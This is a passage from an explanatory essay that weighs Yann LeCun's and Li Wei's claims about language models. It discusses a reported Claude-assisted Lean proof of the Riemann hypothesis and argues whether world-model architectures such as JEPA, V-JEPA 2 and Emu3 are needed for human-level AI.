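The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. It bears more directly on Li Wei, who had used this problem in February 2025 as an example of a task that was "far from validated" for language models. By August 2026 an attempt by Claude had failed, although Anthropic reported that it raised the proven share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest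 problem* said then that the problem was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a full proof found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, in an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is therefore a weaker test of unaided invention than 3-SAT.

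These results refute LeCun's claim that such systems cannot invent solutions to new problems, at least for mathematics, but not his claim about mere scaling. They also don't prove Li Wei right about the source of the gains, because Anthropic has not published enough about how it trained these models for outsiders to tell how much came from larger pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning. The results do fit Li Wei's March 2025 prediction about long research projects. But he had also warned that extreme cases like the Riemann hypothesis reveal little about ordinary use, and by his definition of AGI a famous proof counts for almost nothing, because it replaces so little human work.

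LeCun could reply that a language model working with a proof checker is no longer just a language model. But the checker only makes a long search practical; it doesn't come up with the ideas. If LeCun counts such combinations as a different kind of system, his claim covers only models working alone, and companies no longer use them that way for difficult research. He does not seem to have said publicly which systems he counts as language models, or to have responded to the autumn results. His nearest comment came in Seoul, four days before Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm, when he said that mathematics suits next-word prediction because its sequences are predictable. That might explain why a model can write a valid proof, but it's much harder to see how it explains the discovery of an algorithm that a central hypothesis of the field had ruled out.

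## Whether human-level AI needs a separate world model

In their conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best one. LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs" and calls what they do a "very primitive form" of search. He thinks an intelligent machine should search through predictions of what its actions would lead to, not through strings of text, and that it needs a world model to do this.

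### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that language models lack a world model may mean any of these:

1. A language model has no internal model of the world at all.
2. It has one, but text alone makes it too poor.
3. A good one needs an architecture that does something other than predict the next token.

LeCun's claim is narrower than saying that language models have no model of the world. He tells Manyika that a pure language model "doesn't really have the prediction and planning abilities" that he wants, and in his Harvard slides he said that such models have little knowledge of reality, not that they have none.

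The blunter version would be hard to defend. Most chatbots can predict the results of some actions, for example that a full bottle may tip over if you push it near the top. They might only be repeating something from their training text, but *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. However, an Othello board is a very small world that the list of moves describes completely, and no text describes even a kitchen that well.

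LeCun does assert that text is too poor a source for human-level AI to learn from. In his talks he often compares the text used to train a large language model, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, with what a child sees. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at about 2 million bytes a second, has taken in a similar amount through the eyes alone. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and LeCun's own design discards most of those bytes. His stronger point is that children learn by acting. He tells Manyika that babies of about eight months repeatedly drop toys from a highchair to see whether they fall, and that a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't.

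He is firmest about architecture. He says a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He concludes that a model has to predict "in an abstract representation space, not at the pixel level". In his slides for the April 2026 lecture at Brown, which French Tech Journal (2026) reproduces, he writes that generative prediction "works great for text" but not for images, video or sensor data.

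### How JEPA would push a bottle

Suppose a robot has to push a bottle to the far side of a table without knocking it over. A system built on JEPA, LeCun's proposed architecture, would go about it as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the camera image x into a list of numbers s, called a representation. Ideally s records where the bottle is and how far it leans, and leaves out the reflections on the glass.
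2. A predictor, another network, takes s and a possible action a, such as a gentle push near the base, and predicts the representation that will follow.
3. A planner tries many sequences of actions and compares each predicted outcome with the representation of a goal, such as a photograph of the bottle on the far side.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks again and makes a new plan.

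During training, the software compares each prediction with what the camera saw next. It adjusts the networks to reduce the distance

‖ Predictor(Encoder(xₜ), aₜ) − Encoder(xₜ₊₁) ‖

In LeCun's design, the encoder can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict, whereas a model that had to predict pixels would be penalised for every reflection it got wrong. LeCun compares leaving out these details to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature and ignore the positions of individual molecules.

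The weakness is that an encoder can leave out too much. In the extreme case, called collapse, it produces the same numbers for every image, so each prediction is perfect but the system has learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 reduces this risk by taking the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which makes it harder for the two networks to settle on a trivial answer. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls such systems "notoriously fragile" to build, and describes a newer method from LeCun's team, LeWorldModel, that may make training simpler. Language models avoid this problem because their targets are real tokens that they cannot change.

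### What V-JEPA 2 did with real robots

The best-known test of the idea is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by LeCun and his colleagues at Meta. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of the missing parts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the model correctly named the action in a short clip 77.3% of the time. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, it scored 39.7% when allowed five guesses.

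To model a robot's actions, the team then trained a second predictor on 62 hours of video of robot arms and records of how the arms moved. They used this version, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and gave it no practice or reward for the tasks. The arms always reached a target position. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. They did worse on grasping alone, succeeding in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. Octo, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations, completed the full pick-and-place task in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

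That is a good result for 62 hours of robot data, but the researchers did some of the planning themselves. For the longer tasks, they supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, and the system had to get from each picture to the next. It was also sensitive to the camera's position. Its predictor works autoregressively, using each predicted state to predict the next. The paper acknowledges that errors accumulate over long sequences of such predictions, which is the fault LeCun finds in language models. Abstract representations may well slow this accumulation, but they don't prevent it.

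### What Li Wei says about video and robots

No text by Li Wei on JEPA or LeCun's case for world models has come to light, although he may have written one. In the interview he posted in February 2025, he said only a little about related subjects. He recalled the "shock" of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which he described as a multimodal language model, meaning one that handles more than text. He also said that embodied intelligence, or AI in a physical body, was developing rapidly, and that humanoid robots and mechanical hands were gradually replacing physical work. He didn't give an example of such a robot or explain how a language model would control one.

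Li Wei's other remarks suggest he would reject the claim that language models have no world model. In his post of 14 February 2025, he argued that they learn general patterns from sentences such as "cat chases mouse". But he did not say that a model trained on such sentences could predict where the cat would run.

Li Wei leaves open whether text is too poor a source for human-level AI. He complained that developers had nearly run out of good text, but LeCun's objection would stand even if the supply were endless.

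Li Wei comes closest to contradicting LeCun on architecture, because he expected language models to take over physical as well as intellectual labour. He may have been right that they can at least control robots. Google DeepMind had shown one way in 2023 with RT-2, a model that reads text and camera images and writes a robot's movements as tokens. However, Li Wei uses "LLM" very loosely. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from visual noise and cleans up a whole clip over many steps rather than writing one token after another, so its success is not evidence for next-token prediction. If Li Wei's term includes Sora, the "LLMs" he expected to do physical work might also include systems that LeCun would be glad to build.

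### Whether generating video is enough

OpenAI presented Sora as more than a filmmaking tool. It said it was teaching AI to understand and simulate the physical world in motion, so that models could eventually help with problems that require real-world interaction. The Sora 2 team made a similar case in the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. They said that training on small blocks of space and time gives a model some grasp of physics and of object permanence, the fact that things still exist when out of sight.

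LeCun replied that generating plausible video is not the same as predicting the consequences of actions. He called modeling the world for action by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure", as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. The distinction is fair, because a video generator asked for a falling bottle can show any bottle falling in any way, as long as the result looks right to viewers, while a robot has to predict whether the bottle in front of it will fall if pushed at a certain point with a certain force.

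But a generator can be trained to take actions into account, so the distinction doesn't rule out generative models. The V-JEPA 2 team tried this with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model. Planning one action took about four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many possibilities. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task. This is decent evidence for LeCun's claim that generating pixels is wasteful, but weaker evidence that the approach will fail, since it comes from one comparison by a team with a stake in the result, and computing gets cheaper.

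The better challenge to LeCun is Emu3, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because it does predict the next token. In the Guangming Daily report *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”*, 晋 (2026) explains that Emu3 converts text, images and video into one set of digital building blocks, or tokens, and always predicts the next one. The same model can draw a picture from a description, answer questions about a photograph, and continue a video frame by frame. Earlier systems mostly used separate models for understanding and generating. The work appeared in Nature.

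LeCun had dismissed this approach to Manyika as an attempt to "tokenize the world" that "doesn't work that well". Part of his reasoning seems too strong. Suppose a frame consists of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from 30,000. The number of possible frames then has more than 4,000 digits. No computer could list them all, but the model doesn't have to, because it assigns probabilities to the 30,000 options for one token at a time and builds the frame in 1,000 steps, just as a language model builds a paragraph.

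LeCun's objection still holds on efficiency. Emu3's tokens also leave out some detail, but they must keep enough to rebuild a convincing picture, so the model still uses much of its capacity on reflections and the texture of the table. JEPA can leave these out. Only experiments on the same robots could settle whether that advantage matters more than the simplicity of predicting tokens, and Emu3 has not been tested this way. Its lead researcher, Huang Tiejun, says the method could extend to proposing actions for robots, but so far this is a hope.

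The upgraded Emu3.5 goes some way towards LeCun's goal. After training on long videos, it predicts the next "state", and its makers say it has begun to learn how the world changes over time. LeCun tells Manyika that there are two types of world model, one that predicts what will happen next and one that predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes. Emu3.5 looks like an attempt at the first type, which makes it a world model by LeCun's definition, though not the type he most wants for planning.

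### Whether the two are really rivals

Researchers who agree with LeCun that world models are needed don't necessarily agree with him about how to build them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a growing number of AI entrepreneurs, including Fei-Fei Li, were turning to world models. This trend shows where some of the money and talent is going, but it isn't evidence for LeCun's JEPA in particular.

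Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue that a world model should simulate all the possibilities an agent could act on, so that the agent can reason about them before choosing. LeCun could accept that aim, but they propose to reach it with a generative model, and with representations that mix continuous numbers and discrete units like tokens, at several levels of detail. Generating observations has a practical advantage, because a model that must reproduce what it saw can't succeed by giving the same output for everything. Their proposal shows that someone can accept most of LeCun's critique and still reject his alternative, but it is only a design, so it doesn't prove that generative world models will work better.

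Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, goes further and denies that language models and world models are two kinds of system. He treats a language model as a special, very limited case of a world model, with a continuous range of designs between next-token prediction and JEPA. If the state of the world is the text so far and the action is adding a token, the next state is the longer text. In that world, a language model already has everything LeCun asks for except a rich state and consequences that are hard to predict.

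On this view, developers could move gradually from tokens towards states, and "separate" would be the wrong word for the resulting world model. Dubois finds, however, that each step leaves them with less training data and makes models harder to train. V-JEPA 2, for example, used over a million hours of video, but only 62 hours in which the model could see what a robot had done to cause the next frame.
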